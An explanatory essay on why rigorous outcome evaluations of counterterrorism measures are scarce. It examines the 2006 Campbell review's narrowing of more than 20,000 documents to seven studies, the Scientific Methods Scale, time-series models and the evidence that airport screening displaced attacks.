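# The scarcity of rigorous outcome evaluation in counterterrorism research

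## What it takes to show that a counterterrorism measure works

Counterterrorism covers what governments, companies and international bodies do to prevent terrorist attacks, catch the people who plan them and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Scholars have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, but the one the US State Department has used since 1983 is a fair starting point: premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by sub-national groups or clandestine agents. Counterterrorism measures include airport screening, embassy walls, longer prison sentences, air raids, United Nations resolutions and job schemes for young men.

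Counterterrorism measures became much more expensive after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) cite a US House Budget Committee estimate that spending on homeland security outside the Department of Defense rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. To find out whether such programmes worked, they searched more than 20,000 documents on terrorism and found seven studies that tested a measure with at least moderate rigour. Whether seven is far too few or roughly what one should expect depends on what such a test requires.

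### Metal detectors and the missing comparison

In 1973 airports in the United States began to put passengers through metal detectors, and hijackings, which had been frequent, declined. The decline alone does not show that the detectors caused it. To show that, one would need to know how many hijackings there would have been that year without detectors, which cannot be observed.

Evaluators call what would have happened without a measure the counterfactual. The measure's effect is the difference between the number of incidents that occurred and the number in the counterfactual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had 25 hijackings in the year before it installed metal detectors at its airports and 5 in the year after. If there would have been 25 again without the detectors, they prevented 20. If hijacking was already declining and there would have been 5 anyway, they prevented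 none. The airports' records would be identical in both cases, so they can't show how many hijackings the detectors prevented.

Evaluators also have to decide which outcomes to count. A group that can no longer get a gun onto an aircraft may bomb an embassy instead. Researchers call this shift displacement, and Lum and colleagues found signs of it. Metal detectors can therefore reduce hijackings but do little or nothing to reduce terrorism overall.

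The problem is at its worst when there is nothing to count at all. Imagine a country that suffers one major attack every ten years on average. It brings in a new measure, and five years pass without an attack. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, a measure that does nothing would be followed by five quiet years about 61% of the time. For a measure that halves the rate of attacks the figure is 78%. For one that doubles the rate, perhaps because it angers people who then join a violent group, it is still 37%. So the quiet years are compatible with a programme that works, one that does nothing and one that does harm. They do favour the first a little: someone who began by thinking all three equally likely should end at about 44%, 35% and 21%. That is a long way from knowing. (An attack proves just as little the other way. Even the measure that halves the rate has a 22% chance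 of at least one attack in those five years.)

A measure can also displace attacks from the protected target to somewhere else. An evaluator who counts only incidents at the protected target will then record a success.

### Evaluations that leave the effect untested

An outcome evaluation estimates what a programme changed, compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Terminology varies, however. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the audit office of the US Congress, calls this kind of study an "impact evaluation" and uses "outcome evaluation" for a check on whether the programme met its objectives. A government that aims for fewer than ten hijackings a year may meet that objective for reasons unrelated to its programme, so evaluating whether counterterrorism works means comparing the result with the counterfactual.

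A process evaluation checks whether staff carried out a programme as planned. For metal detectors, this means checking whether the machines arrived, whether they reliably detected a revolver, and whether screeners searched the passengers who set them off. Even if all of this went as planned, the detectors might have had no effect on the number of hijackings. *Preventing Crime* (Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues, 1998), a summary of a large review for the US Congress, describes process evaluations as "perhaps the majority" of the evaluations that the federal government funded. When an outcome evaluation finds no effect, a process evaluation can show whether the idea failed or was never properly tried. Sherman and colleagues think studies that do both are the most informative, but say that agencies rarely fund them.

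Some official assessments examine only the plan. In February 2004 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Effective Strategies Against Terrorism". GAO's task was to determine whether the national strategies stated a purpose, assessed risks, set goals and assigned responsibilities. Lum and colleagues criticise such assessments because they never connect a programme with a measurable outcome, such as the number of attacks, the number of recruits or the public's fear.

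Expert opinion is not enough to show that a measure works. The head of security at a large airport may sincerely believe that the detectors work, and may know things an outsider does not, such as which plots the police broke up. But he has only seen the airport with detectors, so he can only guess what would happen without them, and he has some stake in the answer. Lum and colleagues excluded surveys that asked people whether they felt a programme was effective, along with news articles in which individuals claimed that it was.

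### The Scientific Methods Scale

Outcome evaluations differ in how well they estimate what would have happened without the measure. Criminologists often grade them on the Scientific Methods Scale, which was developed for an independent review of the crime prevention programmes supported by the Justice Department. Congress ordered the review in a 1996 law, and Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland examined more than 500 evaluations for it. They scored each study from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), mainly on how well it ruled out explanations other than the programme. They list four such alternative explanations, and each step up the scale rules out one more.

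A level 1 study shows only a correlation between a programme and an outcome at a single point in time. Suppose someone lists the world's large airports in a given year and finds more hijackings at those with metal detectors than at those without. It is more likely that hijackings led airports to buy detectors than that detectors provoked hijackers, but a level 1 study cannot establish the direction of causation or rule out the other three rival explanations.

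Level 2 puts the events in order. A researcher counts American hijackings in the two years before the detectors and in the two years after. Hijackings in 1974 cannot have caused a decision of 1973, so reverse causation drops out. What remains is what Sherman and colleagues call "history", meaning anything else that changed over the same period. A government that used to shelter hijackers might have begun to send them home. Lum and colleagues give an example from the aftermath of attacks: survivors receive treatment for post-traumatic stress and their scores improve, but survivors without the treatment might have improved just as much. (A study can also score 2 by using a comparison group that nobody has shown to be comparable.)

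Level 3 requires that comparison between two or more comparable units, at least one with the programme and one without. In the invented country that installed detectors, hijackings fell from 25 to 5. If they fell from 20 to 15 in a similar country without detectors, whatever was making hijacking less popular everywhere presumably accounts for a fall of about 5 in both. That leaves a fall of 15 to attribute to the detectors, rather than the 20 in the simple before-and-after count. The comparison controls for history, provided the two countries really are alike, but not for the third rival explanation, chance events inside the treated unit. For example, the police in the first country may have arrested the one gang responsible for most of its hijackings.

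A level 4 study addresses this by comparing many units with and without the programme and controlling for other differences between them. For example, a researcher might compare a hundred embassies, forty of them with reinforced walls, controlling for past attacks, staff size and political violence in the host country. A single arrest or unlucky embassy then no longer determines the result. But the ministry may have chosen those forty using intelligence that appears in no dataset. If it picked the embassies in most danger, the walls can look useless even if they save lives. This is selection bias, the fourth rival explanation. The National Academies give an example from sentencing: judges tend to send offenders with serious records to prison, so a high rate of reoffending among former prisoners may not be an effect of prison.

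Only level 5, random assignment, also removes selection bias. A transport authority might randomly choose which of a hundred railway stations get bag searches. The stations with and without searches would then include about equal numbers at risk of attack, and the two groups would be similar in other ways too, including those nobody thought to measure. Lum and colleagues considered limiting their review to randomised experiments but found that they would have had no studies to report.

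The usual threshold is level 3. Sherman and colleagues listed a programme as working if at least two evaluations at level 3 or above found a statistically significant effect and most of the remaining evidence agreed. They required the same amount of evidence of ineffectiveness to list a programme as not working. A single favourable level 3 study made a programme "promising", and all other programmes were listed as "unknown", meaning that the evidence did not settle whether they worked. They considered requiring two level 5 studies, but that would have left them with very little to report. What Works Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* describes a similar threshold at a British research centre, which shortlists only evaluations that could score 3 or more. Lum and colleagues also used level 3 as a general guide, but warned that moderately rigorous designs are less believable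 than rigorous ones. The warning is fair, since a level 3 study does not rule out two of the four rival explanations.

Governments usually introduce a counterterrorism measure everywhere at once, which leaves no comparable place without it. Researchers therefore use an interrupted time series, which tests whether monthly or quarterly counts shift when the measure begins, after allowing for their earlier pattern. The Maryland team scored this design as a 3, though Lum and colleagues note that some methodologists rate a good time series higher. The design handles a gradual decline well, because the decline is already visible in the earlier counts. It is much weaker when another event occurs in the same month. If metal detectors and a treaty on returning hijackers are introduced together, earlier data cannot separate their effects.

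Hope (2005), in *Pretend It Doesn't Work*, argues that the scale is biased in how it treats programmes that act on whole communities. A similar concern applies to measures that act on whole countries. Even an excellent national policy cannot reach level 5, because nobody can assign it at random, so a reader who treats the score as a measure of merit will favour whatever is easy to randomise.

### Programmes that work on people

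Security measures such as metal detectors make an attack harder to carry out, whoever is planning it. Programmes for preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE) try to stop people from turning to political violence, for instance through mentoring or religious counselling. Lum and colleagues make roughly the same distinction between preventing events and "early risk prevention", which includes foreign aid, employment opportunities and programmes to reduce political or religious fundamentalism.

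Security measures and P/CVE programmes are hard to evaluate for different reasons. A security measure has a date, a place and a target, so evaluators have something to count before and after, and their main worry is displacement. In P/CVE the unit is a person, so a study can include hundreds of participants, and a mentoring scheme with more applicants than places could allocate the places by lot and reach level 5. But hardly any of the participants would ever have attacked anyone. If one in 10,000 would have (an invented figure, though surely not too low for most school programmes), a group of 500 would include an average of 0.05 attackers even without the programme. The most likely result is zero attackers whether the mentoring helps, does nothing or makes a few participants more likely to attack. Evaluators of P/CVE therefore tend to measure something else, such as attitudes, and hope that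 it is connected to violence.

### Systematic reviews and the Campbell Collaboration

A single study seldom settles much, and a person who picks studies by hand can find support for almost anything. A systematic review is meant to prevent such selective use of evidence. In *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, the network that reviews medical research, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues describe a systematic review as an attempt to gather the evidence that fits criteria set beforehand, using explicit methods written down in a protocol. Before searching, the reviewers decide what counts as a relevant programme, an acceptable outcome and an adequate design. They then discard the studies that fail these criteria and report on the rest, whatever their results.

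A review has to search beyond the well-known journals. Sherman and colleagues mention a widely reported bias against publishing results that are not statistically significant, so a review limited to published work would make programmes look better than they are. A review also cannot improve the studies it finds. If every available evaluation of embassy walls suffers from the same selection bias, pooling them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

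The Campbell Collaboration is a non-profit research network, founded in 2000, that produces systematic reviews in fields such as education, social welfare, and crime and justice, roughly as Cochrane does in medicine. Its *Principles* include minimising bias and avoiding duplicate work. It is named after the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, whose textbook with Thomas Cook is also the basis for much of the Scientific Methods Scale. The Collaboration's crime and justice group approved the protocol that Lum, Kennedy and Sherley followed in searching for evaluations of counterterrorism.

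## How the 2006 Campbell review went from 20,000 documents to seven studies

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley published the protocol for their review, *Strategies Related to the Prevention, Detection, Management and Response to Terrorism*, in 2005, a year before the review came out. They planned to look for evaluations of anything that might prevent an attack, detect one in preparation, manage its consequences or respond to it. They also chose level 3 of the Scientific Methods Scale as a guide at that stage, so it is unlikely that they set the threshold later to get a dramatic number.

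### A very wide net

The work began in 2003 with a general survey of writing on terrorism. Lum and colleagues searched seventeen databases, in fields from medicine to economics, and kept every article that mentioned terms related to terrorism or political violence. After removing duplicates, they had 14,006 articles, dating from 1971 to the end of 2002. Their search terms included "riots", "emergency response" and "national security", and they accepted whatever an author called terrorism, although some authors use the word for domestic violence or child abuse. Many of the items were news reports, opinion columns, bulletins or advertisements.

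About 54% of the articles appeared in 2001 and 2002. Neither the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 nor the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 had prompted a similar surge. An outcome evaluation needs data from after a measure begins, and analysing the data and publishing the results takes more time. In early 2002, a writer could hardly have had a time series on the effects of a law passed in October 2001. More than half of the articles therefore came out before anyone could have evaluated the response to 11 September, although researchers could have evaluated older measures.

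Only 6,041 of the articles, or 43%, came from peer-reviewed sources, and even that number suggests a broad definition of the subject. In *How Did 9/11 Affect Terrorism Research?*, Phillips (2021) examined just over 6,000 academic articles on terrorism from 1970 to 2019. Lum and colleagues had collected about as many by the end of 2002, so his criteria were presumably much narrower.

The reviewers then read the abstracts of the peer-reviewed articles to see how many were empirical, counting any quantitative or qualitative analysis of data on terrorism. About 3% of the articles were empirical, another 1% were case studies, and 96% were what the reviewers called thought pieces, which discuss an issue theoretically or offer an opinion. These percentages are somewhat rough, because an abstract may not mention an analysis, and the reviewers counted an article as a case study if its author called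 it one, even if it used data. But even if they missed half of the empirical articles, the true share would be only about 6%.

Few of the 156 empirical articles dealt with measures against terrorism. A quarter concerned victims and how people cope, and nearly a fifth concerned the media and public attitudes. Three articles (1.9%) concerned political responses to terrorism, and one (0.6%) concerned responses by law enforcement. Silke and Schmidt-Petersen (2015) report in *The Golden Age?* that, despite the large volume of later work, reviewers kept finding only a minor shift towards more rigorous collection and analysis of data.

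For the systematic review itself, Lum and colleagues extended the search to December 2004 and added books, government and technical reports, websites and unpublished papers. The book databases produced 6,415 titles. Together with the 14,006 articles that makes 20,421, which is presumably where "over 20,000" comes from. (The extended search must have turned up further articles too, but they give no separate count of those.)

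### From 354 hints to seven studies

| Documents left | What a document needed to get this far | The final seven as a share |
|---|---|---|
| about 20,400 | A mention of terrorism or a related term | 0.03% |
| 354 | A hint in the title or abstract of an interest in evaluation | 2.0% |
| 80 | A copy the reviewers could find, and signs on closer inspection of some evaluation | 8.8% |
| 21 | An empirical test of a measure against an outcome, however weak | 33% |
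| 10 | A design at about level 3 or above | 70% |
| 7 | A subject outside medicine | 100% |

Lum and colleagues eliminated more than 98% of the documents in going from about 20,400 to 354, and they describe this step least. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "evaluation", "effectiveness", "policy" and "works". But "policy" alone must occur in thousands of abstracts about terrorism, so presumably somebody went through the hits by eye and kept those that seemed to concern an evaluation, though Lum and colleagues do not explain how. They also checked the websites of organisations that study terrorism and followed up references in promising articles. The result was 290 articles, reports and other papers, plus 64 books.

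The Campbell review puts these 354 documents at "about 1.5%" of the literature, but 354 out of 20,421 is 1.7%. A share of 1.5% would imply about 23,600 documents. There may have been more documents than the two published counts add up to, or the percentage may have been rounded loosely. Either way, 20,000 is a rough figure.

The reviewers next looked for signs of an actual evaluation. Of the 290 documents that were not books, 94 had abstracts that suggested at least a remote connection with one, and the reviewers obtained 79 of these. They wanted to inspect all 64 books because they expected the abstracts to reveal little, but four university libraries and their affiliates had only 38. One of the 38, Paul Wilkinson's *Terrorism and the Liberal State* (1977), seemed to include an evaluation, which brought the total to 80 documents.

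The reviewers read in full all 80 documents that had looked like evaluations from their abstracts, and kept any that tried to connect a measure with an outcome through an empirical test. They deliberately accepted even a simple correlation, because attacks are rare and data on them are hard to collect. Still, 59 of the 80, nearly three quarters, did not test a counterterrorism measure. Some described how a programme operated. Others called for an evaluation without doing one, studied the effects of terrorism rather than of measures against it, or examined who had dropped out of a programme.

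Of the 21 that did, ten reached level 3 or something equivalent. A study could qualify by comparing places or groups with and without the measure, by attempting some statistical controls, or by using an interrupted time series. The eleven excluded studies included LeVine and Salert's on whether coercion deterred the Palestine Liberation Organisation and Prunckun and Mohr's on the 1986 American air raid on Libya. The reviewers excluded at least one study for its outcome measure. Zussman and Zussman had judged targeted assassinations by the movement of share prices, which the reviewers thought too indirect a measure of terrorism, whatever the quality of the analysis.

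Lum and colleagues did not insist on random assignment, partly because there were no randomised experiments to report and partly because they thought the requirement might be too strict where the outcome is a rare event. Someone who randomly assigned bag searches to railway stations might wait decades before either group had suffered enough attacks to compare, and a foreign ministry is unlikely to leave half its embassies unprotected to create a control group. Requiring experiments would have excluded the existing time series, with no experiments to replace them. Lum and colleagues suggest that experiments might suit programmes for the aftermath of an attack. That seems right, since many people in a trial of trauma therapy already have the symptoms it is supposed to relieve, so an evaluator does not have to wait for another attack.

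Three of the ten remaining studies were medical. One simulated a release of smallpox and compared mass vaccination with targeted vaccination, another tested a drug against nerve agents in monkeys, and the third checked how well a laboratory test detected antibodies to anthrax toxin. The reviewers excluded all three, even though the review's scope included responses to attacks, because their search had found only medical papers that mentioned terrorism, which are not a fair sample of research on smallpox, anthrax or nerve agents, and because they doubted that they had the expertise to interpret the results. The decision looks sensible, since none of the three studied whether anything reduces the number of attacks. However, the reviewers seem to have made it after the search, and a reader who disagrees with it could count ten studies instead of seven.

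### Seven out of what?

The low ratio of seven studies to 20,000 documents mostly reflects how wide the search was. The search included news reports of bombings, which are not evaluations. Leaving out newspapers would have raised the ratio, and adding television transcripts would have lowered it, without changing what anyone knew about metal detectors. Medicine would also have a low ratio if one divided the number of good trials by everything ever printed about disease.

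Of the 354 documents that hinted at an interest in evaluation, seven (2%) were moderately rigorous evaluations. That denominator is still broad, because it includes documents that only proposed or mentioned an evaluation and 41 that the reviewers wanted to see but never found.

Seven of 80, or about 9%, is the more useful figure. If an official read everything in English that looked like an evaluation of a counterterrorism measure, only about that share of the documents would give him at least a moderately rigorous test of a measure meant to reduce terrorism.

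Of the 80 documents, 59 contained no test. Of the 21 that did, 11 failed to meet the threshold for design and ten met it, including three medical studies. The pass rate was therefore nearly half, or a third without the medical studies, which is reasonable given how hard the subject is. Weak methods were a smaller problem than the shortage of attempts to test anything.

Six of the seven studies appeared before 2003, so they make up at most six of the 156 empirical articles in the literature survey, or fewer than one in 25. Even researchers who worked with data on terrorism were nearly always studying something other than the effects of counterterrorism measures.

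Counting measures instead of documents helps show how many evaluations one should expect. The reviewers listed at least 31 kinds of measure discussed in the 94 promising documents, from gas masks and blast-resistant luggage to hostage negotiation. The seven studies deal with about six of them. Comparing counterterrorism with policing also helps. In their 2012 edited book, *Evidence-Based Counterterrorism Policy*, Lum and Kennedy mention that Lum had told the National Academies that evaluations of police interventions outnumbered those of security and counterterrorism measures by more than ten to one. That ratio supports the claim of scarcity better than seven out of 20,000 does, because it compares evaluations with evaluations and so does not depend on how many newspapers somebody searched.

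### What the reviewers could have missed

The documents the reviewers failed to obtain probably made little difference. Of the 79 documents other than books that they did obtain, seven ended up in the review. If the 15 they couldn't obtain were similar, one or two of those would have qualified as well (15 × 7/79 is about 1.3). None of the 38 books they obtained qualified, so there is little reason to expect that any of the 26 missing books would have. This estimate is rough, because documents missing from several large libraries may be unusual, such as technical reports for a government department. But even if five of the 15 had qualified, the review would still have included only 12 studies.

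The restriction to English is harder to assess. Spain, Italy, Germany and Israel all fought long campaigns against violent groups, and scholars or officials there may have evaluated those campaigns in their own languages. One of the seven studies is about the Basque group ETA, but it appeared in an English-language journal. The review provides no basis for estimating how many evaluations exist in Spanish or Hebrew. A dozen more studies would be surprising but not absurd, and they might well cover measures that the seven do not, such as arrests or negotiations.

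The search terms raise a similar doubt. People who commented on the review suggested adding "separatist", "insurgents", "outcome", "consequence" and "result". An economist writing about a curfew might easily use those words instead of "evaluation". The reviewers would have caught some such papers by following references, particularly if they cited one another.

Leaving out medical research does not affect the review's conclusion about preventing attacks, but the conclusion should be read as covering only measures meant to stop terrorists. Lum and colleagues write that there is little scientific knowledge about "most counter-terrorism interventions", yet their definition of an intervention included vaccination and the treatment of traumatised survivors, and they point out that there is a large literature on post-traumatic stress disorder.

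The crime scientist Gloria Laycock criticized the review's rules, and Lum and Kennedy (2012) defended its methods and conclusions in *In Support of Evidence-Based Approaches*. The table shows how much the number of studies depends on the level 3 threshold. Accepting every test, including bare correlations and medical papers, gives 21 studies, which is three times the review's seven but still fewer than the 31 kinds of measure.

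Classified reports are the exception, because they could overturn the conclusion instead of just adding to the count. The reviewers had no access to secret documents and say that they may have missed classified evaluations "(if any)". If an intelligence service had carried out a dozen good ones, we could say only that the public does not know whether these measures work, not that nobody does. The reviewers found no evidence that governments were spending research money on evaluating their programmes, but this is only slight evidence against secret evaluations, which would leave few traces in the places they searched. The review is therefore good evidence of what outsiders could read in 2004, but much weaker evidence of what officials knew.

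### The planned update and later quotations

Lum and colleagues intended to start an update in January 2007 that would have dealt with several of the weaknesses above. They planned to include studies in other languages, add the suggested search terms and an Australian criminology database, and consider country studies and case studies, which scales of methodological rigour normally leave out.

The update seems never to have appeared. The Campbell Collaboration's copy is marked "Last updated: 12 October, 2009", but the authors changed only one passage, on the raid on Libya, and left the search and the count of seven studies as they were. In 2006 they had written that some people had "incorrectly reported" that the raid reduced terrorism, and cited Prunckun and Mohr. The new wording is that Prunckun and Mohr "suggest the possibility" of a long-term deterrent effect. In their 2012 book, Lum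 and Kennedy still cite the 2006 count and mention no newer edition of the review. They call the state of evaluation research "dismal" compared with research on crime prevention.

At least one catalogue uses the misleading 2009 date. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) lists Lum and colleagues under 2009 in its evidence and gap map on the rule of law, a table that arranges existing studies by intervention and outcome to show where there are none. The map also gives the review's methods a high confidence rating. A user could reasonably assume that the search ran until about 2008, but it stopped in December 2004. It therefore did not cover the four years in which one would expect the first evaluations of the measures that governments introduced after 11 September.

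Other writers have misreported what these figures count. *Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) says that the review covered "20,000 evaluated studies" and that just seven of them dealt with whether policies work. In fact, the reviewers eliminated most of the 20,000 documents without opening them, and read 80 in full at the decisive stage. They found 21 studies with some information on effectiveness, most of it weak. The article's main argument does not depend on these errors. *The Billion Dollar Question* (Chicago Policy Review, 2016) makes a milder version of the same mistake when it says that seven studies "met the minimum criteria for evaluation". The minimum was met by 21 studies, and seven remained after the reviewers applied a higher standard and removed the medical papers.

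Both versions make the field look emptier than the review found it, and the reviewers are partly responsible. Lum and colleagues refer in their abstract to "over 20,000 studies we located on terrorism", although they knew the collection included advertisements.

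## What the seven studies found

The seven studies deal mostly with the same few events of the 1970s and 1980s. Landes (1978), the earliest, asked in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* why Americans had stopped hijacking aircraft. Cauley and Im (1988) studied airport screening, embassy security and a United Nations convention to protect diplomats. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *UN Conventions, Technology and Retaliation in the Fight Against Terrorism*, added the 1986 American air raid on Libya. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested the effects of six policies on several kinds of attack at once, and in 2000 they examined whether attacks killed or wounded anyone. Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare (1994) studied six Israeli reprisals, starting with the one after the killing of Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. Barros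 (2003) studied the Basque group ETA.

Economists who model terrorism divide measures into defensive and proactive ones. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), defensive measures make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, and proactive measures are meant to capture or kill the attackers. Metal detectors and embassy walls are defensive, and air raids are proactive. The two types would probably go wrong in different ways, since attackers may respond to a wall by choosing another target, while a raid may give them a new reason to attack.

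### A step in the series

Six of the seven studies use an interrupted time series. Hays (2024), in *Time Series Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes that happens to use metal detectors as an example, gives a simple version of the model:

$$y_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + c_0 I_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of attacks in quarter $t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is the number in the previous quarter. The constant $a_0$ is the number of attacks to expect after a quarter with none. The coefficient $a_1$, which lies between −1 and 1, is the share of last quarter's attacks that carries over into this one, for instance because the same group is still active. The step variable $I_t$ is 0 before the measure begins and 1 from then on. The coefficient $c_0$ is the immediate effect of the measure, and $\varepsilon_t$ covers chance and everything else the model leaves out.

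Suppose $a_0$ is 4 and $a_1$ is 0.5, so each quarter has four attacks plus half the previous quarter's number. Without a measure, the number of attacks stays around 8 per quarter, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8. The government introduces a measure at the start of the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | Attacks | Forecast without the measure (4 plus half of the previous quarter) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
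| 1 | 9 | | |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 (measure begins) | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

From the fifth quarter on, the counts average 2.9 below the forecast, which is the estimate of $c_0$. In practice, an analyst doesn't know $a_0$ and $a_1$ in advance, so a computer picks the three values that together fit the series best. The average count falls from 8 before to 3.5 after, but this drop of 4.5 includes both the immediate effect and some of the carry-over.

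The carry-over also makes the effect grow, because fewer attacks in one quarter lead to fewer in the next. A measure that stays in place eventually changes the quarterly number of attacks by $c_0/(1-a_1)$. In the example, that is −2.9 divided by 0.5, or about −5.8, and attacks settle at a little above 2 per quarter. Several of the papers therefore report both a short-run and a long-run effect for the same measure.

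An air raid happens once, so its variable is a pulse, equal to 1 in the quarter of the raid and 0 in all others. If a raid adds 12 attacks in that quarter and $a_1$ is 0.5, it adds 6 in the next quarter, then 3, and so on towards zero. An analyst who uses this version assumes that the effect fades, and so cannot detect a permanent one.

Airlines in the United States had to start searching all passengers and their carry-on luggage by 5 January 1973, and on 15 February the United States and Cuba signed a treaty requiring each country to extradite or punish hijackers. Both changes fall in the same quarter, so $c_0$ in a quarterly series does not measure the effect of the detectors alone.

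Some screening also began before January 1973. According to a National Academies account of aviation security, President Nixon ordered the airlines to use surveillance equipment in September 1970, and the first rule requiring them to screen all passengers in some way came in February 1972. Some early effect of screening may therefore fall in the "before" period, which would make the step look smaller than it should.

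### Landes and the American hijackings

Landes used regressions to test whether hijackings became rarer as hijackers faced a higher chance of capture within a year, a higher chance of prison once caught, a longer likely sentence, and a greater risk of being shot. He measured the rate of hijacking both by quarter and by the number of days or flights between hijackings. His regressions did not include a step variable for metal detectors.

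Landes's data, from the Federal Aviation Administration, cover 143 American hijackings and attempts. There were 124 from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten more by the autumn of 1976. About half of the quarters since 1961 had no hijackings and therefore no capture rate, so he filled the gaps with estimates from a separate regression.

Landes tested whether hijacking declined because it was a fad that had run its course, using the number of hijackings outside the United States to measure how fashionable the crime was. He estimated that if the fad had been half as strong from 1968 to 1972, there would have been 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings. If the authorities had caught 80% of hijackers in those years instead of 45%, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer. He also found that American capture rates did not predict hijackings abroad, although one would expect them to if their link with American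 hijackings were a coincidence of timing.

He fitted his equations to data up to the end of 1972, then projected how many hijackings there would have been from 1973 to 1976 if there had been no compulsory screening and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The projections were between 52 and 71. Eleven hijackings took place, so by this estimate the new regime prevented between 41 and 60. (His concluding summary gives the upper figure as 67 and doesn't explain the difference.) He attributed a little over half of the reduction to the searches and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. Each hijacking prevented cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million, not counting the time passengers spent in queues.

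A projection of this kind is reliable only if hijackers in 1975 would have behaved like those in 1970, and their behavior was already changing. In 1969, 96% of them wanted to go to Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% did, partly because they had heard how Cuba treated hijackers. For a time, some hijackers demanded a ransom and a parachute, but this stopped after eighteen attempts, only one of which succeeded.

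Landes's own counts allow a cruder check of his estimates. Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 in the years after. If American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 40, or 29 more than there were. That difference is lower than any of his estimates. But some foreign airports tightened their own security in those years, which would make the foreign decline steeper than it would have been without screening. It is hard to conclude from these figures that the detectors and the treaty together did nothing.

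### Hijackings down, other attacks up

Lum and colleagues extracted 86 findings from the seven papers, each an estimate of how much a counterterrorism measure changed the number of events of a given type per period. They averaged the findings for each kind of measure, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the model is right, the 95% interval in the table is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

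| Measure and outcome | Average change in events per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screening: hijackings | −6.3 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport screening: other attacks | +6.8 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| Airport screening: all outcomes | −0.96 | −2.91 to 0.998 |
| Fortified embassies and protection of diplomats | −0.45 | −2.17 to 1.27 |
| Raid on Libya, short run | +15.33 | 3.46 to 27.2 |
| Socialist government in Spain, or end of the Cold War | +6.16 | −0.46 to 12.79 |
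| All findings with a standard error | +0.30 | −0.98 to 1.59 |

(The interval for hijackings probably contains a misprint. The unrounded average is −6.25, and an interval centred on it would end at −3.71. Nothing of importance depends on this.)

A fall of 6.3 hijackings is large, given that Landes counted 298 worldwide from 1968 to 1972, or about 15 a quarter, although the other papers used a different list of hijackings. But the row below hijackings shows an increase of about the same size in bombings, hostage-taking, assassinations and other attacks, so anyone who looked only at hijackings would overestimate the success of metal detectors against terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades programmes, rates airport security measures as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, which is a fair reading of the hijackings row.

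Enders and Sandler explain the pattern by displacement. They assume that a terrorist group has limited money and people and spends them where they achieve most. Metal detectors raise the price of a hijacking but leave the price of a kidnapping where it was, so the group moves some of its effort to kidnapping. To test this they used a vector autoregression, in which the analyst estimates several series together and lets each depend on the past of the others. With only hijackings $h$ and other hostage-takings $k$, the equations would be:

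$$h_t = a_0 + a_1 h_{t-1} + a_2 k_{t-1} + c_h I_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$k_t = b_0 + b_1 k_{t-1} + b_2 h_{t-1} + c_k I_t + \eta_t$$

The last term in each equation is again chance. If the detectors displace attacks, $c_h$ should be negative and $c_k$ positive. An analyst who estimates only the first equation will miss $c_k$. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell after the detectors came in, while other hostage attacks and assassinations rose. They also found that some kinds of attack are complements, which rise and fall together, so a measure against one may also reduce the other. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article on Enders's work, describes the substitution after 1973 as one for one, with the total number of incidents unchanged.

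This account goes further than the statistics, which show only that hijackings were lower and other attacks higher after the beginning of 1973, allowing for the earlier pattern. If some groups became more violent in the mid-1970s for reasons unconnected with airports, $c_k$ could be positive without any displacement. Quarterly worldwide totals don't show whether the groups that had hijacked aircraft were the ones that took up kidnapping, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Research on ordinary crime is another reason for caution, since criminologists often find that protecting one target displaces little crime, and sometimes that unprotected targets nearby become safer too.

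Hijackers who wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom had no reason to turn to assassination instead. If the detectors mainly stopped these hijackers, they could hardly have caused the rise in political violence. A later re-analysis gives some support to this explanation. In *Testing a rational choice model*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackings by motive and found that the measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

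That result casts doubt on both of the usual lessons from 1973. If terrorists kept hijacking at the same rate, metal detectors reduced other criminal hijackings but did little against terrorism, and there was no drop in terrorist hijackings for kidnappings to replace. Enders and Sandler did find a drop in the hijackings on their list of international incidents. The two teams may disagree because they counted different hijackings as terrorism. Their disagreement affects whether there was any displacement to explain, and the averages in the Campbell review cannot resolve it.

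### What the net figure counts

The review's figure for all outcomes of airport screening, −0.96, is an average over findings, not the net change in the number of attacks, although Lum and colleagues write that the good and bad effects cancel out. If screening led to 6 fewer hijackings, 6 more bombings and 6 more kidnappings a quarter, the total would rise by 6, but the average of the three findings would be +2. If the paper reported the hijacking result twice, once for the short run and once for the long run, the average would drop to zero even though the number of attacks would be the same.

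Adding up the findings would not work either, because the outcomes overlap. A bomb that kills someone counts as a bombing in one paper and again as an event with deaths in another. So the published figures don't show whether total attacks rose or fell after 1973.

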